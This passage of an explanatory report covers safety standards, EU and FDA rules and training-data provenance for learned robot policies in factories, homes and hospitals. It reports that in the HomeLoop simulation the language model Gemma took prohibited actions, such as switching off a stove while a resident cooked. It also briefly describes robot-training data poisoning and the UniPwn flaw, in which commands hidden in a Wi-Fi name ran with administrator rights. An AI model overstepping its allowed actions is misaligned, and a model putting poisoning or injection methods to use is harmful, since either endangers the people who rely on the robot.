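Defective products can also injure people outside the factory. If the housings hold brake sensors and the arm cracks some of them, a driver could be hurt months later. The factory can treat the policy as untrusted here too by adding a separate inspection station. If the arm damages one housing in 100 and the inspection catches 95% of the damaged ones, about one housing in 2,000 leaves the factory damaged. If that is too many for the product, the manufacturer needs a better inspection or a better policy, which could come from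 better data.

The object an arm holds can also make a safety calculation wrong. Some cells have no fence and allow contact with workers, relying on power and force limiting to keep it safe. IBF Solutions explains that ISO 10218-2 sets force limits, which usually matter for contact over a large area, and pressure limits, which matter most for sharp edges. It distinguishes between contact that clamps a body part and contact that only pushes it away. Suppose the integrator tests the arm with a rounded housing that presses on a worker's hand with 50 newtons over five square centimetres, or 10 newtons per square centimetre. If somebody leaves a screwdriver in the bin and the policy picks it up, the tip could apply the same force over a tenth of a square centimetre, or 500 newtons per square centimetre. A programmed robot would probably fail to grasp the screwdriver, but a learned policy may succeed,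 so the integrator has to control what can get into the bin or keep people away from the arm.

### Robots that fall without power

The separation formula assumes that a stopped robot stays in place. A two-legged robot has to keep moving its joints to stay upright, so if a safety function cuts the power, the robot may fall on the person the function was meant to protect. A robot 1.7 metres tall can land on somebody 1.7 metres away. Adding its height to the example's 1.09 metres gives about 2.8 metres, which is more space than many factories could leave around every robot.

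ISO's proposal for a new standard noted that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, and that such robots were already in use. The resulting standard, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*), was still a committee draft in June 2026, with further rounds of comment and voting to come before publication. A second part will cover the integration of these robots into workplaces.

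The component supplier Novanta takes part in the working group. Its *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* gives a July 2025 start for development and a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. Until then, a factory that wants two-legged robots has to work out its own safe response for each situation, such as crouching before the power goes off. Crouching relies on a balance controller that keeps working during an emergency, so the engineer has to trust at least some of the software that moves the robot.

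A mobile manipulator, an arm on a wheeled base, is less of a problem because it normally stays upright without power. But its base can carry the arm to places that nobody assessed. ISO's separate standard for industrial mobile robots is also still a draft.

### What EU law requires from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It requires that a fault in a control system's hardware or logic not lead to a hazardous situation. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. A loss of power must not create a hazard either, which is difficult to ensure for a robot that falls without power. These rules suit an engineer who treats the policy as untrusted, because they concern what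 the machine does after something has gone wrong.

The Regulation requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data critical to meeting the safety requirements and ensure they are "adequately protected against accidental or intentional corruption". In the housing cell, this would include the scanner's software and the settings file. It probably wouldn't include the training episodes, because the cell protects the worker whatever the policy learned. If the manufacturer relied on the policy to avoid people, the policy's weights would become critical, and arguably its training data would too. The Regulation doesn't define "adequately". "Corruption" seems to mean damage to data, so a recording that was wrong from the start may fall outside the rule.

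The machine also has to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of any legitimate or illegitimate intervention in its software or configuration. Two kinds of record have fixed retention periods:

| Record | How long the manufacturer must enable it to be kept |
|---|---|
| Interventions, and versions of safety software uploaded after sale | Five years after the upload |
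| Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, in machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy | One year after collection |

Both records serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies, so these provisions give an injured worker no access to the records. The provisions also do not require a history of the training data. Loading new policy weights probably counts as modifying software, so the evidence should show that somebody changed the policy, but not which episodes produced the change.

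The European Union's rules are stricter for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must assess them. In one form of assessment, the body examines the design documents and a specimen, then issues a certificate valid for at most five years. The manufacturer must report any later change that may affect compliance and get additional approval for it. A company that retrained its learned person detector every month could therefore need a new approval each time.

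The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear which detectors this covers. The term could cover only detectors that keep learning while in use, or also those trained by machine learning whose weights are now fixed. The picking policy is outside the category on either reading, as long as it performs no safety function.

If a machine keeps learning, its control system must also keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules, even during a learning phase, if that could cause a hazard. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from any change in behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale.

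If sensor data controls safety-related operations, the technical documentation must also describe, "where appropriate", the system's capabilities and limitations and the data, development, testing and validation processes behind it. This requirement sets no standard for the data's accuracy or coverage.

Manufacturers normally show compliance by following a harmonised standard, because those who do are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. IBF Solutions reports that both parts of ISO 10218:2025 became harmonised on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive. A manufacturer who sells a robot after 20 January 2027 should check that they are also harmonised under the new Regulation.

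### The AI requirements still to be written

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including some that serve as safety components in products. A machine with a learned person detector could therefore have fallen under two sets of technical rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

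Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B laws, and the technical requirements must come through the product law itself. The Omnibus deleted machinery from Section A and added the Machinery Regulation to Section B.

The European Commission now has to write the missing requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the member states. These acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements on risk management, data (Article 10), documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also reflect its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.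 The acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

That could leave about eighteen months in which the Machinery Regulation applies without detailed requirements for the training data of a learned safety component, though its general safety requirements would still apply. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can also use standards written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of compliance for high-risk AI in machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation by the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, notes that legislators said they aimed to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

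Even then, the new data requirements may never apply to an ordinary picking policy. They will cover AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk because the systems are safety components or are themselves machinery products. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety function to one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The European Union's explanatory text excludes systems meant solely for automation or better performance, which fairly describes a policy that moves housings.

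A component also counts as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. In the housing cell, a faulty policy can drop a part, but the protective stop keeps the moving arm away from the worker. The manufacturer therefore has a good argument that the policy isn't a safety component. That argument would fail if the manufacturer removed the scanner and relied on the policy to detect the worker.

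## Robots in homes

The protective stop in the factory example works because the worker and the moving arm never need to share a space. A household robot has to hand somebody a cup or reach past a child to clear a table. If it had to stop whenever a person came within 1.09 metres, the distance calculated for the housing cell, it would stand still much of the time in a small kitchen. The learned policy therefore has a larger role in avoiding harm, and its data matters more than it would for a robot behind a fence.

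### Why a home has no specification

Unlike the integrator of a work cell, the maker of a household robot can't describe in advance the conditions the robot will work in. Owners move furniture, pets lie in the way, and visitors bring toddlers. Nobody in the home has trained as an operator, and the person nearest the emergency stop may be a young child.

Nobody runs an acceptance test when a home robot is delivered, either. Showing a failure rate below 1% requires 300 trials without a failure, which would take 25 hours for one five-minute chore in one home, and the result would no longer apply once someone rearranged the kitchen. In practice, the maker has to test the robot in a sample of homes before sale and argue that the buyer's home is similar enough.

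A simulation called *HomeLoop* (2026) shows that results from a single house can overstate how well a robot will perform across homes. In one test, the language model Gemma directed a simulated robot and the household's connected devices. Researchers tested 174 combinations of task and home across ten homes, after checking that a scripted program could complete every one. Gemma completed 73 of them, or 42.0%. If it had done as well as it did on the same tasks in the main test house, it would have completed 105, or 60.3%.

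In the new homes, Gemma also took prohibited actions, in 15 episodes, which it had not done in the main run. It switched off the stove while a resident was cooking in seven of the eight homes where researchers tested this. Each combination ran only once, and the test measured decisions more than hand movements, so it does not show how often a real robot would drop a plate.

### How 1X collects data

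The American company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid household robot, in October 2025. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* gives the price as $20,000, or $499 a month. NEO is about 168 centimetres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms, and has fisheye cameras and four microphones.

1X trains its robot partly on data from teleoperation, in which an operator in a virtual-reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body. 1X has explained that it tries a new task this way first because, if a person can do the task using only what the robot senses, a neural network should in principle manage it too. This is a sensible way to check whether the cameras show enough, but it does not indicate how many recordings a policy would need, because the operator already has a lifetime of experience handling objects such as wet glasses.

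Customers' homes are the next source of training data. 1X promises on its product page, *NEO*, that the robot will have "basic autonomy" at delivery. If NEO doesn't know a chore, the owner can book a session in which a 1X employee supervises the robot remotely to get the chore done and help it learn. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask buyers to let operators look into their homes to collect training data, and that its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expected operators to do most of the work at first. Owners can decide when an operator takes control, blur people in the picture and mark no-go zones.

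1X says its factory can build 10,000 robots a year. If that many robots each contributed one hour of recordings a week, they would match Zerith's 10,000-hour collection every week.

Recordings of the robot working alone, including its failures, could be valuable too. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence trains on both autonomous recordings and failures. Each episode is labelled with its speed, its quality on a scale from 1 to 5, and any stretch in which the robot made a mistake. When the robot is at work, it is instructed to do fast, high-quality work without mistakes. People label the mistakes by reviewing the recordings. If a maker of household robots used this method on its customers' data, strangers might watch recordings of a family's kitchen even when no operator had been driving the robot.

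### What 1X has published about validation

There is little evidence on NEO's reliability. According to SlashGear, The Wall Street Journal tested NEO for a day at 1X's headquarters in October 2025, and a person in a headset controlled everything it did. Børnich has said NEO will do most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well at first.

1X (2026) announced in April that its factory in Hayward, California, had started full production. The first robots were going to the company's laboratory and to "Internal Home Testing", with customer shipments planned for the same year. The head of manufacturing said 1X was building "the world's safest, most reliable humanoid robots", but gave no failure rate. 1X also said it had sold its first year's production, more than 10,000 robots, in five days. However, under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), a pre-order is a refundable deposit and a place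 on a waiting list, so the figure is better evidence that people are interested in the robot than that they have judged it good enough to buy.

The same terms describe all performance data as "no more than a general illustration" and exclude any warranty that the robot will match it. They also limit 1X's liability to the $200 deposit, as far as the law allows. 1X may promise more in the terms of sale, which buyers see only when they purchase.

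A buyer would need to know how many homes 1X has tested NEO in, which chores it attempted, and how often it fell or touched someone unexpectedly. The figures would also have to separate the policy's work from the operators'. If NEO finishes 90 of 100 loads of laundry, but an expert takes over and finishes 60 of them, the policy has finished only 30 alone. An advertised success rate of 90% would then mostly reflect the experts' work. The service would still be useful, but that rate would tell the buyer little about what happens when no expert is available.

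Some of NEO's safety comes from its body. SlashGear reports that synthetic tendons move its joints and limit how much force it can exert by accident. This protection, like a factory's force limit, doesn't depend on what the policy learned. It would help if NEO's arm bumped into someone, but not if the robot spilled a pan of boiling water. The 30-kilogram robot could also seriously hurt a toddler by falling on them.

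### Testing a policy in unfamiliar homes

The clearest published test of a learned policy in unfamiliar homes comes from Physical Intelligence. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) collected about 400 hours of recordings from wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes, then tested the policy in three real homes absent from its training data. The robot had to put dishes in a sink, items in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. They averaged ten trials for each task in each home, about 90 in all, and report that the robot consistently succeeded.

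Their scores measure progress rather than completed jobs. The dishes task starts with four dishes and gives one point for picking up each dish and one for placing it in the sink. A robot that puts three dishes in the sink and ignores the fourth scores 6 out of 8, or 75%. Some runs in the paper's evaluations were cancelled because of robot failures, lack of time or other causes. Black and colleagues excluded these runs from the results, so the scores leave out some breakdowns that an owner would experience.

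Progress scores and completion rates can differ a lot. *RoboChallenge* (2025), a separate evaluation on a fixed set of tasks, reports both for π0.5. The policy completed 43.7% of trials on average, with a progress score of 62.2 out of 100. When clearing a dining table, it scored 58.5 for progress but finished only 10% of the time. These tasks were not in unfamiliar homes, so the figures can't be used to convert Black and colleagues' scores into success rates.

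Three homes are also a small sample, however many trials each one hosts. Suppose the robot had worked perfectly in all three, and that they were a random sample. If p is the share of homes in which it would fail, the calculation from the 3/n rule becomes

(1 − p)³ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 63%. Even a perfect result would therefore be compatible with failure in more than half of all homes. (The shortcut 3/n is useless for samples this small, since it gives 100%.) Repeating the dishes task another hundred times in the same kitchen would not improve this limit.

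To study generalisation, Black and colleagues trained versions of the policy on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the amount of data seen in this stage of training constant. They then tested the versions in mock homes, where performance generally improved as the number of locations grew. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. For a maker with a limited budget, an hour of recording in a new home may be more useful than another hour in a familiar one.

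In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than the mobile robots' household data, including other robots, laboratory tasks and the web. Policies trained only on the household data did much worse, even when that data came from the test homes. Verifying this policy's training data would therefore mean checking far more than the 400 hours recorded in homes, including material such as web images whose origins may be very hard to trace.

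Accurate data would not have solved all the robot's problems. Black and colleagues report that it struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles, that its arm could block its view of a spill it was supposed to wipe, and that it sometimes opened and closed a drawer repeatedly. The policy sent target positions to the motors 50 times a second, without collision detection. That may be acceptable in a supervised experiment, but in a family's home nothing would stop the robot from pushing a drawer shut on a child's fingers.

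Later work has broadened the tests without establishing reliability. Ai and colleagues claim that π0.7 can follow a wide range of instructions in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) reports tests in unfamiliar settings and independent evaluations at three outside institutions, which are stronger evidence than a developer's own claims. However, in the tests in unfamiliar settings, researchers manually specified where the robot should make contact with each object, which a household robot would have to work out itself.

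In *RoboColosseum*, the widest test so far, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) made 5,699 paired comparisons of robot policies and AI agents at 124 sites, including homes, offices and food courts. They conclude that every system struggled to complete open-ended tasks reliably. They also gave several policies 100 demonstrations for each of five tasks on a Unitree G1 humanoid, recorded at the test site. None of the policies completed any of the tasks, though average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. The G1 is a different robot from NEO, but the result suggests that a few careful demonstrations in the buyer's home may not be enough.

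### When a stranger gets into the robot

A robot that sends out recordings and accepts operators' commands also gives intruders more ways to break in. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, including its Go2 robot dog and the G1.

Owners connect these robots to Wi-Fi by sending the network's name and password from a phone over Bluetooth. Makris and Finisterre found that every robot encrypted this exchange with the same keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could use them on the others. The robot then put the network name into a system command without checking it. An attacker within Bluetooth range could hide instructions in the name, and the robot would run them with full administrator rights. An infected robot could then attack others nearby.

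*Data security is the foundation of trust in physical AI* (Fankhauser, 2026) mentions the G1's keys and a flaw in consumer robot vacuums. A software engineer accidentally found the flaw and gained control of the devices, including their cameras and microphones. Fankhauser runs ANYbotics, which sells inspection robots and advertises their security, so he has a commercial reason to stress such failures.

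These intrusions can do three kinds of damage, and each needs a different remedy.

| Loss | What the intruder does | Would signed recordings help? |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Watches or listens through the robot | No, because a signature doesn't hide anything |
| Control | Moves the robot | No, though authenticated commands might |
| Data integrity | Changes recordings, settings or the policy's weights | Yes for recordings, if the intruder can't use the signing key |

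Administrator rights can allow all three. Fankhauser describes the vacuum flaw as involving the first two, and neither case is known to have involved altered training data. A maker that retrains on recordings from its fleet should still worry about altered data. An intruder with access to several robots could supply many more than the three poisoned episodes that Bühler and Schutera needed, though a fleet's dataset would also be much larger than theirs. A break-in at a few homes could then affect the policy that runs on every robot in the fleet.

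### Tracing an episode without exposing a family

Suppose a household robot records itself loading a family's dishwasher. A good provenance record would include the robot's serial number, the time, the operator's name and the family's consent. Engineers can use the serial number to find every episode from a faulty camera. If the family withdraws its consent, the record shows which files to delete and which policies were trained on them. But anyone who obtains the record also learns when the family was at home and which operator could see into its kitchen.

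Blurring faces only partly protects a household's privacy. The video may still show a letter on the counter or a pill bottle by the sink, and the serial number identifies the household even if nothing in the picture does. Nguyen and colleagues blur faces and anonymise identities in their recordings. Fankhauser goes further and recommends removing faces, voices and other identifying details before the data leaves the customer's site.

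Any of these edits changes the file's hash, so the camera's original signature no longer verifies. A program that checks only the signature can't distinguish a blurred face from a forged gripper position. The maker can deal with this in two ways, and both have drawbacks.

The robot's maker can blur the video inside the robot and sign the result. The unblurred video never has to leave the home, but nobody can check afterwards whether the software also blurred the gripper or missed a face in a mirror. Alternatively, the camera can sign the original, and the maker can sign the blurred copy with a reference to the original. An auditor could compare the two, but somebody would have to store the unblurred video, which the family wanted to avoid. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the originals in secure storage for 90 days, let an auditor compare a random sample, and then delete them. After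 that, an investigator would have to trust the auditor's result.

The serial number needs a similar compromise. The maker can replace it with a random code and have a separate custodian keep the list that links codes to households. Engineers can then find all the episodes from one faulty camera without learning which household it was in. But if the code never changes, one recognisable video is enough to identify the family in all its other episodes. Changing the code every month reduces that risk but spreads a year-long camera fault over twelve codes, which only the custodian can connect. EU data-protection law would still treat the coded records as personal data when held by anyone able to link them to a household.

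Privacy controls can also affect how the robot behaves. An operator who sees a blurred figure may not notice that a child is holding out a hand. A policy trained on blurred people may respond differently to unblurred people when the robot is in use. Families will probably make bedrooms and bathrooms no-go zones, so the dataset will contain few of them, and a robot later allowed into those rooms will have had little practice there. In each case, the recordings could be authentic and accurate but still leave the policy badly prepared.

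Consent is also a problem, because the buyer can agree to 1X's terms but guests, cleaners and children do not. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which the pre-order terms require buyers to accept, covers contact details, payments and website use. It does not mention video or audio from a robot, or training a control policy on them. Its paragraph on children says only that the website is not directed at them and that 1X doesn't knowingly collect their data. 1X may cover household recordings in a separate agreement, which is clearly needed for a robot that films family life.

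### What the rules require

The international safety standard that most closely fits a robot like NEO is ISO 13482, published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers mobile servant robots, which carry and fetch things, and robots that physically assist or transport people. Its method resembles that of the factory standard. ISO has circulated a draft revision that widens the scope to service robots, so a maker should check which edition is current before relying on it.

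In the United States and Canada, UL 3300 covers service, education and entertainment robots and sets requirements for hazards such as fire, electric shock and moving parts. US federal law does not generally require consumer robots to be approved before sale, so following UL 3300 is usually voluntary, though a retailer or insurer may insist on it.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding and covers connected products in general. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, the main requirements will oblige makers to protect data, commands and software against unauthorised changes, collect only the data the product needs, and provide security updates. Encryption keys shared by every robot, like Unitree's, would be hard to justify under these rules. Robots put on the market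 before that date will mostly be exempt from the main requirements unless the maker substantially modifies them, but the reporting duty covers them too.

*EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* (Payne, 2026) notes that the Machinery Regulation leaves some consumer products to other EU laws, so it may add little for household robots.

| Rule | Status | Does it specifically require evidence about training data? |
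|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Voluntary; 2014 edition under revision | No, in the 2014 edition |
| UL 3300 | Usually voluntary | No |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 2026; main duties from December 2027 | No, though it protects data that the product handles |

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest, because its integrity requirement covers recordings stored on the robot and can extend to online services the robot needs to work. It would give a maker good reason to stop intruders from altering an episode as it leaves the home. It doesn't require the maker to show that the episode's label is right, that its clocks agree, or that the homes in the dataset resemble the buyer's.

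## Robots in hospitals

A hospital may use one robot to carry medicines and linen along a corridor and another to operate on patients. Even if their policies were trained in much the same way, their failures have little in common.

The factory's solution, a protective stop, mostly works for the delivery robot. It can halt the robot if a patient with a walking frame steps in front of it. The robot has to move slowly because the corridor is public, and it can still block a resuscitation team when it stops. Its most dangerous mistake may be taking the right drugs to the wrong ward, which a protective stop wouldn't prevent. Levin's cryptographic remedy suits this problem because a pharmacy order is a short file that a pharmacist can check and sign, and the drawer can stay locked until the ward's code matches the order.

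A surgical robot has to touch the patient, so a separation distance cannot protect them. Limiting the robot's force helps little, because cutting the wrong duct takes little force. Stopping can also do harm if the robot has just cut an artery without sealing it. The surgeon is currently the main protection. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) notes that almost a quarter of operations in the United States use robots, and that a surgeon controls every movement. A learned policy would take over some of the surgeon's control.

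### Learning to clip and cut

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, Science Robotics, 2025) trained a policy for one stage of gallbladder removal. The robot must place three clips on the duct that drains the gallbladder and cut the duct, then do the same to the artery. With the initial grasp and the movements between steps, this makes 17 tasks.

The training data is public. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, on 34 gallbladders from dead pigs. A surgical resident trained two research assistants without clinical qualifications, who recorded the demonstrations by teleoperating a research version of the da Vinci surgical robot. One assistant recorded those on 31 of the 34 gallbladders. The assistants repeated each task many times on the same gallbladder, using clips that did not lock and scissors that did not fully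 close until the last repetition.

In about 28% of the demonstrations, the assistant deliberately put an instrument in the wrong place, then showed how to correct it. SRT-H learns from these recordings with two models. According to the article *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a planner takes the five latest endoscope images every three seconds, selects the next task and predicts whether the robot needs a correction. If it does, the planner selects one, such as "move right arm to the right". A second model turns the selected instruction and the camera images into about two seconds of movement. The planner selected the right task 97% of the time and was right about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but it selected the right correction only 70% of the time.

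Kim and colleagues tested the robot on eight gallbladders that were not in the training data. It completed all 17 tasks on each, while people loaded clips and changed tools. ZME Science reports that the robot corrected itself an average of six times per procedure. In one case shown on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reached for both tubes at once before the planner redirected it. Recovery matters because errors accumulate. If a robot could not recover and completed each task 99% of the time, it would complete all 17 only 84% of the time (0.99^17).

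The robot succeeded in all eight attempts, but a sample this small is compatible with a failure rate as high as about 31%. This is the 95% upper confidence bound, found by solving (1 − p)^8 = 0.05 for the failure rate p. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was also nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

The training conditions were much easier than an operation on a patient. Somebody had already dissected the tissue to expose both tubes, a clamp held back the bile, and the tissue did not bleed or move with breathing. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of tissues because of abnormal anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. This made the dataset less representative, since patients with unusual anatomy also need operations.

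The recordings also had known faults. One wrist camera was upside down in every recording of one tissue, others sat at varying angles, and the cameras and the robot had no shared clock. The team filled in some jaw positions with calculated values to imitate a closing cut. The robot still succeeded eight times. This is only weak evidence against the strong reading of the verify-first claim, because the team had reviewed every demonstration and documented the faults.

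Hansen and colleagues cite the policy's success as evidence that their video and movement data agree. This reverses the order Levin proposes, because it uses the robot's performance to check the data. The check is reasonable for gross errors, but eight procedures would probably not expose a rare error.

It isn't clear which demonstrations trained the tested policy. The project's page lists about 18,000, while *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports roughly 16,000, lasting 17 hours in total. The difference may come from counting or filtering. A provenance record linking the policy's weights to a list of demonstrations would show which ones were used.

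### Operating on live animals

A later system has operated on living tissue. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 usable demonstrations of appendix removal on four live rabbits, totaling 135 minutes. They trained a policy on this data and used it to control two robot arms operating on four other rabbits.

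The policy completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, a program that monitors the arm's joint limits stopped the operation at the handover, before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation. If only the three attempts by the policy count, its failure rate could be as high as 63%, the same limit as for π0.5's three homes.

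A model was supposed to recognise the stage of the operation from the video, but its output matched the surgeon's judgement on only 24.6% of control steps. The surgeon therefore decided when the policy should move to the next stage and pressed a key to advance it.

Some safeguards did not depend on what the policy had learned. The cutting current could flow only if the policy's request was strong enough and came twice in a row, the jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. These conditions would prevent a stray burn in open space, but only the operator could have noticed if the jaws had closed on the bowel instead of the appendix.

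Yee and colleagues also measured how much a constant delay harms a policy, a question the audits of public datasets left open. In their earlier recordings on rabbit cadavers, the reading for an instrument's depth lagged 325 milliseconds behind the reading for its angle. They trained one policy with the delays corrected and one without, then ran each 16 times in simulation. The corrected policy lifted the tissue safely in 81% of runs and the uncorrected one in 19%. Yet the uncorrected policy was slightly better at predicting the actions in recordings it had not seen, so a developer who compared the two only on that measure would have chosen the wrong one.

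Training first on the cadaver recordings made little difference once the policy had at least half of the live-animal data. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue needs demonstrations on live tissue. That is plausible, but they did not test a policy on a live rabbit after training it only on cadaver recordings, so their results don't show how well SRT-H would work on live tissue.

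Neither system has operated on a patient. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) describes autonomous surgery as largely confined to academic research, and the review *From the operating room to the cloud* calls the evidence mostly preclinical.

### What the FDA asks for

To sell such a robot in the United States, a company would need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. For many devices, the maker only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A robot that cuts tissue by itself would probably have no equivalent, so its maker would need to provide more evidence of its own. The corridor robot usually falls outside these rules because its maker does not intend it to diagnose or treat anyone.

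*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the FDA's fullest account of what it wants to know about a learned component. It was still a draft in July 2026, and an FDA agenda puts the final version on its "B-list" of guidance that the agency will finish if resources permit. The draft shows what reviewers are likely to ask, but a maker can satisfy the law in another way.

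Verifying the data behind a hospital robot requires knowing where the data came from, including the sites, the equipment and the reasons for excluding cases. To meet this requirement, SRT-H would have to disclose the abnormal anatomies it left out.

The draft also asks the maker to keep test data independent of training data. ImitateCholec has about 540 demonstrations per gallbladder, so with a random split, nearly every test recording would show an organ that also appears in the training data. Splitting by patient avoids this, and keeping whole hospitals out of training is stricter.

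Reference labels are harder to establish for surgery than for diagnosis. A biopsy can show whether a program was right about a tumour, but two good surgeons may disagree about where a clip should go. The draft's questions therefore cover how the maker established the right answer, who labelled the data, how they resolved disagreements, and whether the data represents the patients the device is for. Data from pig tissue can't establish that last point, even if it is well documented.

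The draft lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats to consider. Since 2023, makers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have also had a legal duty to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, maintain processes that keep the device reasonably secure, and supply a list of its software components. The list records the provenance of the code and would reveal an outdated library, but it doesn't have to identify any training episodes.

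| Rule or document | Status in 2026 | Does it bind the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| AI lifecycle guidance | Draft in July | No |
| Guidance on change control plans | Final, August 2025 | No, though an authorised plan does |
| Cybersecurity guidance | Final | No |
| Cybersecurity duties in the statute | In force since 2023 | Yes |
| Quality management regulation | Revised version in force since February | Yes |

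### Adding one hospital's recordings

Retraining poses a problem for regulators because it can change a device's behaviour without changing any of its parts. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and what risks they bring. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain that once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the covered changes without a new application for each. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). An earlier final version dates from December 2024, and RAPS (2024), an association of regulatory professionals, noted that it had a new section on version control and maintenance of the plans.

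Suppose the FDA has authorised a robot that clips and cuts during gallbladder removal, and the plan allows retraining on more operations of the same kind. The maker trained the original policy on data from 20 hospitals. A new hospital then contributes 300 recordings, and the maker trains a new version on the combined data.

| What the maker must show again | How far a provenance record shortens the work |
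|---|---|
| The source of the 300 recordings, and permission to use them | Almost entirely, if the hospital kept the record from the start |
| That no test patient is in the training data | Greatly, because a program can compare patient codes |
| That the labels are right | Slightly: it shows who labelled each recording |
| That the data still represents the intended patients | Partly, if it includes age, weight and diagnosis |
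| That the separate safeguards still work | Greatly, if hashes show that their software and settings are unchanged |
| That the new weights are secure on the way to each robot | Partly: a signature can show that the right file arrived |
| That the new policy operates at least as well as the old | Hardly at all |

The last row is the most expensive to carry out because the maker has to run the new policy through the full set of performance tests, including cases from the old hospitals. All 300 recordings may be authentic and accurate, but if the new hospital uses a clip applier with longer jaws, learning from them could make the robot misjudge the distance at the other 20 hospitals.

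Testing many new versions raises the chance that one passes by luck. Suppose a version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing a test for improvement. If the maker trains ten such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The chance would be lower if the versions were tested on the same patients, because the results would not be fully independent, but the maker could still release a version that passed by luck. A record of every attempt, including the rejected ones, would let a reviewer see this. The history of the test data therefore matters as much here as the history of the training data, which is what developers usually mean by provenance.

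The record can also show that a change falls outside the plan. If 40 of the 300 patients are children and the FDA authorised the robot only for adults, the maker can leave out the children's recordings. To offer the robot for children, the maker will probably need a new application.

### Two EU laws, one assessment

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires clinical evidence for a surgical robot, and a notified body has to assess it. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems also apply directly to medical devices, which the Digital Omnibus left in Section A of the Act's Annex I. The corridor robot would normally count as machinery, which the Omnibus moved to Section B, so those requirements would not apply to it directly.

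An AI system in a Section A product is high-risk if the product needs a third-party assessment and the system is either a safety component or the product itself. A surgical policy would almost certainly qualify, because its failure would endanger the patient and, unlike the maker of the factory's picking policy, its maker can't point to a protective stop.

Under the amended wording in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the maker follows only the procedure in medical device law. As part of that procedure, the notified body also checks the AI Act's requirements, including those on training data. Where medical device law already gives equal protection, the Commission can limit the duplicate duties.

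| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Existing device notified bodies gain the power, under certain conditions, to assess the AI requirements for 18 months |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidelines on combining the two laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's acts limiting duplicate duties |
| 27 January 2028 | The 18-month power ends |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk duties begin to apply to AI in medical devices |

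The temporary power therefore runs out about six months before the duties apply. Notified bodies can apply for full designation under the AI Act at any time, but if few have it by 2028, makers may have to wait for an assessment.

The European Union also gives existing products a grace period. A maker that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the duties apply can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. The explanatory text does not say whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a maker has a reason to keep an old policy in service even when better data is available. A December 2025 Commission proposal to move medical devices to Section B would change much of this if it becomes law.

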